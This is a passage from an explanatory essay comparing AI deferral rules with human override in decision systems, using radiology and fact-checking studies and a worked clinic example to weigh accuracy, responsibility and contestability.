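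This design reverses override, because the machine has the final say over the person's answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to ask a person, what to show that person, and how to combine the person's answer with its own. It learns from past interactions how people's answers change with what they see. If the cost of a person's time changes, the clinic can get a new rule without retraining. In three tests, including one with radiologists' recorded answers, the system matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with. But the records of past interactions have to cover the ways of presenting the AI's answer that the clinic might want to use.

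Simpler mixed designs may be enough. Fact-checkers who saw only one of three signals, like those of a traffic light, had a predicted accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 73.5% for those who saw the exact probability. In the maze study by Li and colleagues, whenever a model let the person move first, it also recommended a direction, which the person could ignore.

### What changes as models improve

Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, in place of GPT-4o. The best arrangement still gave people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than before, and it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The researchers tested no new participants and assumed that people would respond to a probability from the new model as the 2024 participants had to the same probability from the old one.

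Amin and colleagues predict that, for any amount of overlap, the AI alone will eventually do best if AI improves and people don't get better at using it. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study in which improving the AI lowered the accuracy of people who worked with it.

Deferral based on the image alone can stop helping while the person could still correct some of the model's errors. Suppose the clinic's model improves from 80% to 91% accuracy on the 200 faint scans. The reader averages 90% on them, so the best rule based on the image defers none and gets 182 right. But she is still right on 96% of the 150 patients who have older scans. An ideal reader who saw the model's answers would rely on her own reading for those 150, getting 144 right, and accept the model's answer on the other 50, for an average total of 189.5. The clinic could get the same result with only 150 readings if the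 rejector could tell from the patient record that older scans existed, even without access to the scans themselves.

Developers who want to keep people useful as models improve can either teach people when to trust themselves or record where they have extra information so the system can use it. Neither option helps with these patients once the AI can read the older scans too.

### The case for override

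The strongest argument for override is that the person may know something nobody recorded. A doctor may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the file suggests, and no rejector can account for that. A person who sees every case can also notice that a new scanner has made the model unreliable, even when its confidence is high.

Responsibility is another argument. When a radiologist signs a report, the patient knows who decided and can ask why. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest it. In the United States, according to the paper on the radiology experiment, approved AI tools for clinical decisions usually support a doctor rather than act alone.

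But a person can sign off on a decision without really checking it. A radiologist who has seconds for each scan and almost always accepts the AI's answer takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. The argument from responsibility is convincing only if she has the time, information and authority to disagree.

### The case for deferral

The strongest argument for deferral is that it directs people's limited attention to the cases where records show it helps most. In the invented clinic, even an ideal reader needs 800 more readings to get four more scans right, and the radiology experiment gives little reason to expect a real reader to do as well. Records can also show patterns that people can't see in themselves, such as which scans a radiologist tends to misread.

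Deferral also applies the same threshold to every patient, although the results of deferred cases still depend on who reads them. At the hospital in the embolism study, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to override the AI. A patient's result could therefore depend on who was on duty.

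A written threshold can also be easier to contest than many private judgements. A patient group or regulator can ask who set it, how many cancers fall below it and whether it works worse for some groups, and the clinic can answer by having people check a random sample of the cases the model kept. Finding out why each of 400 radiologists accepted or rejected the AI's answer is much harder. For an individual patient, though, "your score was below the threshold" is a poor explanation, so the clinic still needs a person who can reopen the case and change the result.
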